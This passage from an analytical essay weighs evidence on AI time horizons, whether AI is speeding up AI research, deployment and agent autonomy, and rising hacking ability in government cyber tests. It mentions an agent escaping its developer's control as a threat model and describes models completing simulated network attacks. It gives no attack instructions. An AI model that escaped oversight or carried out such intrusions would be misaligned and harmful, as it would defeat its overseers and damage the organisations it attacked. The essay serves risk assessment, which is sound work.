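The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also a prediction, based on his rule of thumb that five extra index points double the 80% horizon. For OpenAI, the implied horizon is 33 × 16 minutes, or almost nine hours. That is more than twice the four hours he gives for Mythos Preview, METR's last data point before the November update. By the same rule, an error of five index points would halve or double the gap.

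The effect of task choice on the company figures is harder to determine. Researchers may give agents jobs they expect the agents to do well, which would make the agents look better than they are. Or they may give them jobs that are harder than METR's tasks of the same length, which would make the agents look worse. Naam thinks selection is a bigger problem for the benchmarks, because they include only work that a computer can mark right or wrong.

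OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Suppose an agent succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks involving the code that runs finished models. If its work were split evenly between the two, its average success rate would be 52%. If researchers came to trust the agent and made that code three-quarters of its work, the average would fall to 38.5% without any change in the model. A company could remove this effect by reporting success on a fixed mix of tasks.

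More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't be used to test this claim.

We can use METR's formula to roughly check OpenAI's figures. If we treat the tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, we can draw a curve through the two success rates for each month.

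| Estimate from OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | about 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

At 50% success, the length of real OpenAI tasks that AI can do seems to have grown nearly as fast as on METR's benchmark. At 80% success, it hardly grew, which fits Naam's claim. But the 80% estimates are sensitive to small changes in the data, because they describe tasks much shorter than those used to calculate them. If March's success rate on the longer tasks had been 12% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have shrunk slightly over the period. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly coincidence, since his figure includes the upward adjustment and this one doesn't.

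The company data are good evidence that a METR horizon greatly overstates the length of everyday work an agent can do reliably, but much weaker evidence about how fast that length is growing.

### From 40 hours to a working month

To extend a trend, we count how many doublings separate the present horizon from the target and multiply by the doubling time:

months = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(target ÷ present horizon)

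A working month is about 167 hours. Naam cites an estimate that the present horizon is 30 to 40 hours, which Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, inferred from Anthropic's internal capability index. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes 2.06 doublings. That is about 7 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, midway between METR's rates since 2023 and since 2024, and about 14 months if it doubles every seven months, as in the 2025 paper.

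If the tasks AI can do in real work are 33 times shorter than those it can do on the benchmark, and both lengths grow equally fast, reaching a given length in real work takes another 5.04 doublings. That adds 18 months at the faster rate and 35 months at the slower one. With the smaller gap of 3.3 times, it adds 6 or 12 months.

| Months until the horizon is 167 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
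|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | 7 | 14 |
| Real work, 3.3-fold gap | 14 | 26 |
| Real work, 33-fold gap | 26 | 50 |

The 40-hour starting point may be wrong. Todd's figure is beyond the range METR's old tasks could measure, and Naam gives it without a success rate, whereas his 33-fold gap is for an 80% success rate. Starting from 20 hours would add one doubling to every entry in the table.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, is more careful about the starting point. It fits its trend only to models with 50% horizons of 16 hours or less, then extends the trend to estimate when horizons will reach a working day, week, month and year. It resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates. The paper notes that this range omits the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks, which January's revision showed to be large.

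Naam rejects the assumption that horizons on real work and on the benchmark grow equally fast, and that dispute matters more than the size of the gap between them. If the rough estimates from OpenAI's data each continued at their own rate, the 50% horizon on real work would reach 167 hours in a little over two and a half years. The 80% horizon would take more than 14 years, though the same caution about a single percentage point in March applies. Someone who fears what an AI agent could do with many attempts has reason to plan around the earlier date, while an employer who wants to leave an agent alone with a month's work should expect a longer wait.

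## Checking whether AI is speeding up AI research

A forecast with a fixed doubling time assumes that AI research keeps its present pace. If AI speeds up AI research, future growth will be faster than past growth, and this possibility is much of the reason safety research is urgent. A capability that is two years away at the present pace is one year away at double the pace. Safety researchers then lose a year of work, unless AI speeds up their research as much.

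The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable, but could happen before most institutions are ready for it.

### From faster coding to faster progress

People use "acceleration" for four things: a rising share of code written by AI, hours saved by a researcher, a faster research programme, and faster gains in model capability. Only the last directly measures how soon dangerous capabilities could arrive. The first three contribute to it, but a gain in one can lead to a smaller gain in the next.

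Suppose coding makes up 60% of the work on a new model, and AI makes it ten times faster. The other 40%, such as choosing what to try and waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 40 + 6 = 46, so the whole is about 2.2 times faster. In general, if AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster,

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

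Even if coding took no time at all, the project would be only 2.5 times faster.

Capability progress speeds up less than algorithmic progress does, because slightly less than half of it comes from growing compute, by Ho and colleagues' central estimates. If a tenfold gain in coding speed lets researchers find better algorithms 2.2 times as fast, and compute grows as before, capability rises about 1.6 times as fast.

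### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is weak evidence that Claude speeds up the work, because an engineer who dictates every change to Claude and checks every line could reach 100% without saving any time.

The amount of code is more informative. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

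A simple model shows where a figure like his can come from. If research output is proportional to the square root of the product of code and other work, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If each new line is only half as useful, the gain falls to about 2. Readers of Kwa also discussed a stricter bottleneck, in which every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Someone who used to split her time equally between coding and other work could then at most double her code, even if writing it took no time. An eightfold rise would exceed that limit, unless much of the extra code is padding or adds little to the research.

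Researchers' own estimates of the time they save are less reliable. In METR's 2025 trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. They thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The trial used tools from early 2025, and METR (2026) concluded that newer models probably do speed programmers up. It also found that its trial design had become unreliable because the people and tasks in the trial were no longer representative. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median estimate was that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR gave reasons to doubt these estimates too.

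Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains. Redwood Research similarly doubted an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it guessed that well-informed staff would put the equivalent increase in their working speed nearer to 1.5 times.

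Anthropic also uses its own models to rate how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. They put the share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. The bottleneck formula is a reason to be careful with the 26% figure. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, research would be only 1.35 times faster. But Claude does help with the rest, so the figure could also understate its effect.

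Anthropic's formal judgements have been more cautious than its polls, but METR has criticised them too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, which provided little evidence about risk. It also says that Anthropic overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic judged its research to be significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. METR then compared the public August report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", AP reported.

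### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of its access. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and figures for spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

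METR measured capability with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared the index's growth rate since October 2025 with its earlier rate. Thomas gives a hypothetical example in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*: if the index used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 30, its rate has doubled. METR estimated that Anthropic's new rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

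Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. This range is wider than the interval for the index because it also reflects doubts about what the index measures.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz argues that data from the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

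METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). By that estimate, if Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI helped mainly by assisting staff, and few of its contributions were fully autonomous. METR was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

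| What it measures | Figure for Anthropic | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | more than 80% | May 2026 |
| Code merged per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | April to June 2026 |
| Productivity, as staff estimate it | about 12 times | October 2026 |
| Speed of research, as Anthropic judges it | less than 2 times | August 2026 |
| Growth of the capability index, by METR's estimate | 1.9 times the earlier rate | since October 2025 |

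We can check whether the last row is plausible. If the split between compute and algorithms that Ho and colleagues found applies to Anthropic, and compute grows no faster than before, a 1.9-fold gain in capability requires algorithms to improve about 2.7 times as fast. For AI to cause all of that, it would have to speed up at least 63% of the research work. That is possible, but AI would have to speed up much more than coding, unless coding is a larger part of Anthropic's research than in the earlier example. The split is uncertain and comes from other companies' models, so this calculation can test the size of the claim but can't refute it.

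Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its conclusions freely and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

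His second reason is serious, since publishing the causes of an acceleration could spread it. But another independent team, or a government, could still read the full text in confidence. Until one does, the estimate of 1.9 is better supported than the 80%, because it comes from a defined index, while the attribution to AI depends much more on evidence that outsiders can't see.

### Rival explanations for the doubling

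According to Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because money also buys researchers, data and chips for experiments. The two explanations also overlap. When Anthropic pays to run thousands of Claude agents on research, an economist can count the cost as higher spending and METR can count the result as help from AI. The distinction matters for forecasts because a speed-up that depends on ever larger budgets will fade when the budgets stop growing.

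Naam thinks that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with its rivals. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written after the release of Mythos, had already listed catching up as a possible explanation, along with a fluke and an unusually large one-time increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that the model was about five times as large.

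If Anthropic used to improve at the same rate as the frontier, it would have had to start about 11 months behind to gain 1.9 years of progress in one year purely by catching up. A smaller lag could explain only part of the doubling. The public data are consistent with some catching up, since Claude Fable 5 scored close to the industry's earlier trend. Catching up can't explain gains that take Anthropic's unreleased models beyond the frontier, but outsiders can't compare those models with its rivals' unreleased ones.

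Another possible one-time cause is that developers have shifted compute into reinforcement learning, which they can do without growing their total training compute any faster. Ord thinks they have nearly exhausted this source of progress, and *METR Time Horizons* also predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

The index also consists largely of tasks that are easy to check. METR accepts that it may therefore overstate progress on "messy" work. OpenAI's data on real tasks give some support for this, since agents' 80% horizon on those tasks barely grew between March and October. But many steps in AI research are easy to check, such as testing whether a change to the training method reduces a model's error. Anthropic reported in June that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but still fell well short of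 them at choosing goals. Even if progress is accelerating only on tasks that are easy to check, it could still speed up a good part of AI research.

The choice of baseline matters too. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues found that progress across the industry had already sped up by April 2024, and most of the baseline period comes after that.

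### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even if AI caused most of the doubling, the speed-up might not grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, sets out simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research (introduced in METR 2026). In models of this kind, the growth of the speed-up depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find.

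Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs 1.6 times as much research as the one before, it takes 1.6/2, or 80%, as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much research as the one before, the next three take 15, 19 and 23 months. The AI researchers are equally fast in both cases, which differ only in how quickly ideas get harder to find.

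The example assumes that research needs only labour, but researchers also need compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the dispute over whether labour can replace compute. If every experiment needs a fixed number of chips, a hundred times as many AI researchers with the same chips can choose better experiments but can't run more of them. Progress would then depend on how fast the chip supply grows. If the researchers can learn as much from smaller experiments, the chip supply limits progress less.

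METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or compute, including compute for experiments, would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding changed several times as it received more detail, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Twelve months is also too short to show whether a loop can sustain itself.

### Evidence that would separate a jump from a loop

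A year's average doesn't show whether the pace jumped or climbed steadily. If Anthropic's pace jumped to 1.9 times the old rate in October 2025 and stayed there, the average over the next 12 months would be 1.9. A steady rise from 1.0 to 2.8 over the same period would give the same average, but the pace in the following year would be very different.

| Explanation | Average pace, year to October 2026 | Average pace, following year |
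|---|---|---|
| Catching up, now complete | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| One lasting speed-up | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Speed-up that keeps growing at the same rate | 1.9 | 3.7 |

METR's summary mentions signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, which would favour the bottom row, but the public can't examine them. Anthropic could help by publishing the index every quarter, using the same tests each time and including unreleased models. It could also report how much compute it needs to reach a fixed level of performance, which measures algorithmic progress more directly than a mix of benchmarks does.

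Separating AI's contribution from the effect of spending would take an experiment. Anthropic could give similar research teams equal staff and compute, randomly assign some an older Claude, and compare what the teams achieve over several months. If each new model produced a larger advantage than the last, that would be strong evidence of a growing feedback loop, while a constant advantage would point to a one-time gain.

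Another year of index scores would probably be enough to tell the rows of the table apart. In the bottom row, though, Anthropic would make as much progress in that year as it would have made in 3.7 years at its old pace.

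## Measuring deployment

Deployment, the use of models in work and daily life, determines how much damage a given fault can do. People who argue for safety research cite it separately from faster research, which can make models more capable without affecting anyone outside the laboratory. If 700 million people each have one conversation a week with a model, and one conversation in a million goes dangerously wrong, there will be 700 dangerous conversations a week. The damage also depends on how much authority people give a model. A model that only drafts a bank transfer can waste its user's time, but one that can send the transfer can empty the account. Deployment also makes a model harder to withdraw. Even if a developer can switch off a chatbot in minutes, a hospital that has reorganised its wards around it may need months to restore the old procedures.

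### Users and revenue

About a year ago, Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. Only the companies that run these systems can count their users directly, so outsiders have difficulty checking such figures.

Counting users gives the same weight to someone who asks one question a week and someone who works with a model all day. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to this in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They note that almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began switching between models automatically. For most of that year, then, hardly any ChatGPT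 users were using the models that the capability trends described, and a change in the product closed much of the gap between capability and use.

Payment is better evidence that people find a product useful. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (2026) mentions a poll in which people overwhelmingly said they would not pay extra for AI on their devices. Yet Anthropic's revenue rose fivefold within months. AI companies usually report revenue as an annual rate extrapolated from a recent month or quarter, so the figures are not audited sales for a year. Revenue can also understate growth in use. If the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, and prices follow, a company with flat revenue could be selling five to ten times as much AI of that quality as a year earlier.

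### The Census Bureau's two questions

The US Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they use AI. The bureau has no AI product to sell, so it is a more neutral source than a developer, although firms still report their own use. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use "in any business function", according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The first three figures below come from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, and the last comes from the bureau.

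| What the bureau asked about | Date | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Producing goods or services | Start of 2024 | 4.6% |
| Producing goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
| Any business function | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| Any business function | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17% to 20% |

Joining the two series makes the share of firms using AI appear to rise from 10% to 17.3% in two months, a doubling time of two and a half months. At that rate, every firm in the country would have been using AI by late May 2026, but the actual share that month was about a fifth.

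The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the 7.3-point jump to firms that use AI in marketing, administration or finance, which the old question left out. Poleg fitted a trend to the old series alone in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* and found that adoption had been rising by 4.4 percentage points a year since August 2024, up from 1.2 before. Two months of growth at that pace would add about 0.7 points, so the new wording accounts for roughly 6.6 points of the jump. Poleg calls the 2024 acceleration exploratory because his method picks the date that best fits the data.

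Multiplying the old figures by 1.73 wouldn't repair the series, because that would assume AI had always spread through marketing and accounts departments at the same pace as through production. To link the series properly, the bureau would have to ask comparable firms both questions at the same time. Without that, an advocate can say that use in production roughly doubled between early 2024 and September 2025, and that use for any purpose stayed between 17% and 20% over the following winter and spring, but can't combine the two into a single trend.

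The headline figure also counts every firm equally, whatever its size. The Census Bureau found that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. A hypothetical economy might have 90 firms of ten people, 15% of which use AI, and ten firms of 500 people, 37% of which do. Only 17% of its firms would use AI, but those firms would employ 34% of its workers. This may partly explain why 38% of employees told the polling company Gallup in late 2025 that their workplace had adopted AI. According to The Indian Express, that share had hardly changed since the previous quarter.

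### How much of the work AI does

The Census survey counts a firm as a user even if it uses AI only once a month to write an advertisement, so hours are a better measure of depth of use. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) cites a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Averaged over all workers, use of AI took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made the hours in which it was used about 25% more productive.

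Company-level results look similar. In a large survey that The Indian Express reported in February 2026, 80% of firms said AI was having no effect on their productivity or employment. That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the spread of AI "surprisingly slow".

Programming is the main exception. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and reported that people who use Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. It also reported that the share of projects with signs of agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. The 20-hour average covers only people who chose this tool, so it isn't directly comparable to an average for all workers. Still, it means some people now do a large part of their job through an AI agent, which a national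 average doesn't show.

### Permission to act without approval

The most detailed public evidence on autonomy comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched this off and let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

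Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Not every interruption is oversight, either. About a third supplied missing context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

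Most unsupervised runs are short, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as new users arrived. Because the increase was smooth and didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, the company concluded that people were giving existing models less freedom than the models could handle. These times aren't comparable with METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task takes a person.

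An agent's tools determine what it can do on its own. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) by agents that its customers had built. It found that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% had a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Nearly half were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

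The published averages are reassuring, but they don't show how many of the about 8,000 irreversible actions in that sample (0.8%) a person approved. Human involvement also fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, which include finding unknown security flaws.

Anthropic produced these figures about its own product. Claude classified the records, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff could not read them to check the classifications. The figures may overstate the agents' autonomy, because customers may review the work at a later stage that Anthropic can't see. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests.

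### Use inside AI companies

AI companies use their models before the public can, and user counts barely reflect this internal use. Ten thousand employees would add about 0.001% to a total of 700 million users. But those employees can give an agent access to the code and computers used to build the next model. OpenAI's agents, for instance, already launch and monitor training runs.

There is little public evidence about how autonomously AI models work inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks from Anthropic staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The fall in interventions could reflect better work or less attentive supervision, but the higher success rate suggests better work. For safety, it would be more useful to know how long each company uses a model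 internally before release, how many agents it runs, and what they can change without approval. Companies could publish this without revealing how they train their models.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed argument that slow deployment weakens the case for urgency. They compare AI with electricity, and don't claim that it will stay weak. They separate four steps: inventing new methods, developing products, individuals or firms deciding to use them, and that use spreading through society. Each step has a limit on how fast it can go. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a firm has to redesign its work around the model, and much of what its staff know isn't written down where a model could learn it. Factories had electric power for decades before it raised productivity much, because the gains came only when owners rebuilt the factories around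 production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. They give safety as a main reason, citing a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

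They conclude from this that risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". If so, the speed of capability research matters much less, because people can learn from early failures and add rules and controls before use becomes widespread. For example, regulators introduced new limits on trading after automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010.

The sepsis tool is awkward evidence for this view. Its failures show why hospitals should be slow to adopt AI, but hospitals had already adopted the tool when those failures came to light. Individual staff can also use a chatbot without waiting for their institution to decide. On individual use, the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite a survey in which the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

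### What the 2026 figures support

The adoption data from 2026 are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that change will take decades in most of the economy. Four-fifths of American firms reported no use of AI in any function that spring, and agents did little outside software. Programming, where adoption has been fast, fits their view less well. It has unusual advantages, since a computer can test the output and a programmer can often undo a mistake. But AI could also speed up AI research through programming, so fast adoption there matters more than programming's share of the economy suggests.

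The figures can't yet confirm a forecast that adoption will take decades. In the old Census series, 10% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2025. That share would reach 50% in late 2034 if it rose steadily at Poleg's rate of 4.4 percentage points a year, or in early 2029 if it kept doubling every 18 months, as it roughly had since early 2024. Both projections fit the past data reasonably well, and the bureau no longer asks the survey question whose answers would show which is right.

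Narayanan told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026) that he still expects AI's main effects to take decades. But he now states a condition more prominently. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, and conceded in a footnote that this would make them more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is not such a break, but it makes the condition harder to dismiss.

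Slow adoption by organisations does not delay every AI risk. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without going through that process.

| Harm | What has to happen first | Does it wait for wide adoption? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad automated decisions across hospitals, courts or banks | Institutions buy the system and rely on it | Yes |
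| Widespread job losses | Firms reorganise their work | Yes |
| A serious fault in a popular chatbot | Very many people use it | They already do |
| A cyberattack or pathogen made with AI's help | One capable attacker gets access | No |
| An agent that escapes its developer's control | The developer tests it or uses it internally | No |
| AI research that speeds itself up | A few AI companies use their own models | No |

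Narayanan and Kapoor need other arguments for the last three rows. On misuse, they argue that the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and that governments should invest in making society more resilient. On control, they write in AI as Normal Technology that people can keep AI systems in check without first solving the problem of giving them the right goals, and that doing so doesn't seem especially hard. They also say that a reader can consistently accept either their economic argument or their safety argument while rejecting the other. Evidence that firms adopt AI slowly therefore doesn't support their claim about control.

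Slow adoption can make misuse more dangerous. An attacker can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital or water company may take years to buy and install the defences the same model makes possible.

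## Testing whether risks grow with capability

The danger from a lone attacker or a misbehaving agent depends mainly on the model itself. The trends in compute, test scores and users don't show whether a more capable model is more dangerous, since its developer may have learned to guard it better.

The claim that risks grow with capability would have good support if dangerous abilities rose along with general ability, unwanted behaviour persisted or worsened in stronger models, and safeguards improved too slowly to compensate. Suppose a new model makes attackers who get its help five times as likely to succeed. The expected number of successful attacks stays the same if better safeguards cut the number of attackers who get help to a fifth, but rises to 2.5 times its previous level if they only cut it by half.

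### Attacks on computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured models' hacking ability since 2023. Models succeeded at fewer than 9% of its apprentice-level tasks that year and about half by 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the institute's parent department, DSIT. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. Such tasks can require ten years of experience.

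AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies time horizons to hacking. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then gave each model 2.5 million tokens per task and calculated the model's 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

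In November 2025 the institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which raises the estimated growth from 2.8 to 5.9 times a year. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so it doesn't depend on one exceptional result.

Two models then exceeded the trend. On every attempt, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI couldn't tell how long a task the models could complete, or whether they had started a faster trend. AISI's token limit also lowers scores. Without it, the newest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate their time horizons.

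The institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. Its early ranges had no defenders, and the designers had planted a way in. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of them, The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small company. A newer version of the model later completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10.

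The latest result, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), came out on 1 December 2026 and describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. The institute spent five months on the range with SpecterOps, a security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models' only instruction was to take administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs.

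| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

With twelve successes in twelve attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 74%, but even that would be a very large increase from no successes. OpenAI released the two Astra models less than three months apart, and in that time the median cost of a successful attack fell by about 60%.

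Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

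The most serious omission is that no security team, human or AI, was watching the network and ready to respond, although automated protection ran on the machines. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test of the model's hacking skills, suggests why a security team could change the result. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. The ability to break in therefore improved between the two models while the ability to avoid detection hardly changed, and Zero Energy mostly tested breaking in. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

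Scores for single skills rose by 6 and 15 points, while complete attacks went from never succeeding to succeeding in every finished run. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but the pattern matches the earlier ten-step example.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the Zero Energy result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help, given the security that the NCSC commonly finds. Nobody has measured this, so the claim rests on his expert judgement. Whether AI can break into some networks is a more relevant question than whether it can break into well-defended ones, since an attacker can choose the weakest targets.

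### Help for novices in biology

The biology evidence is more mixed. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on AISI's written biology questions, and frontier models have since far outscored them. AI also made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as the internet alone did, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But two studies from February 2026 suggest that AI helps much less with laboratory work than with work at a computer.

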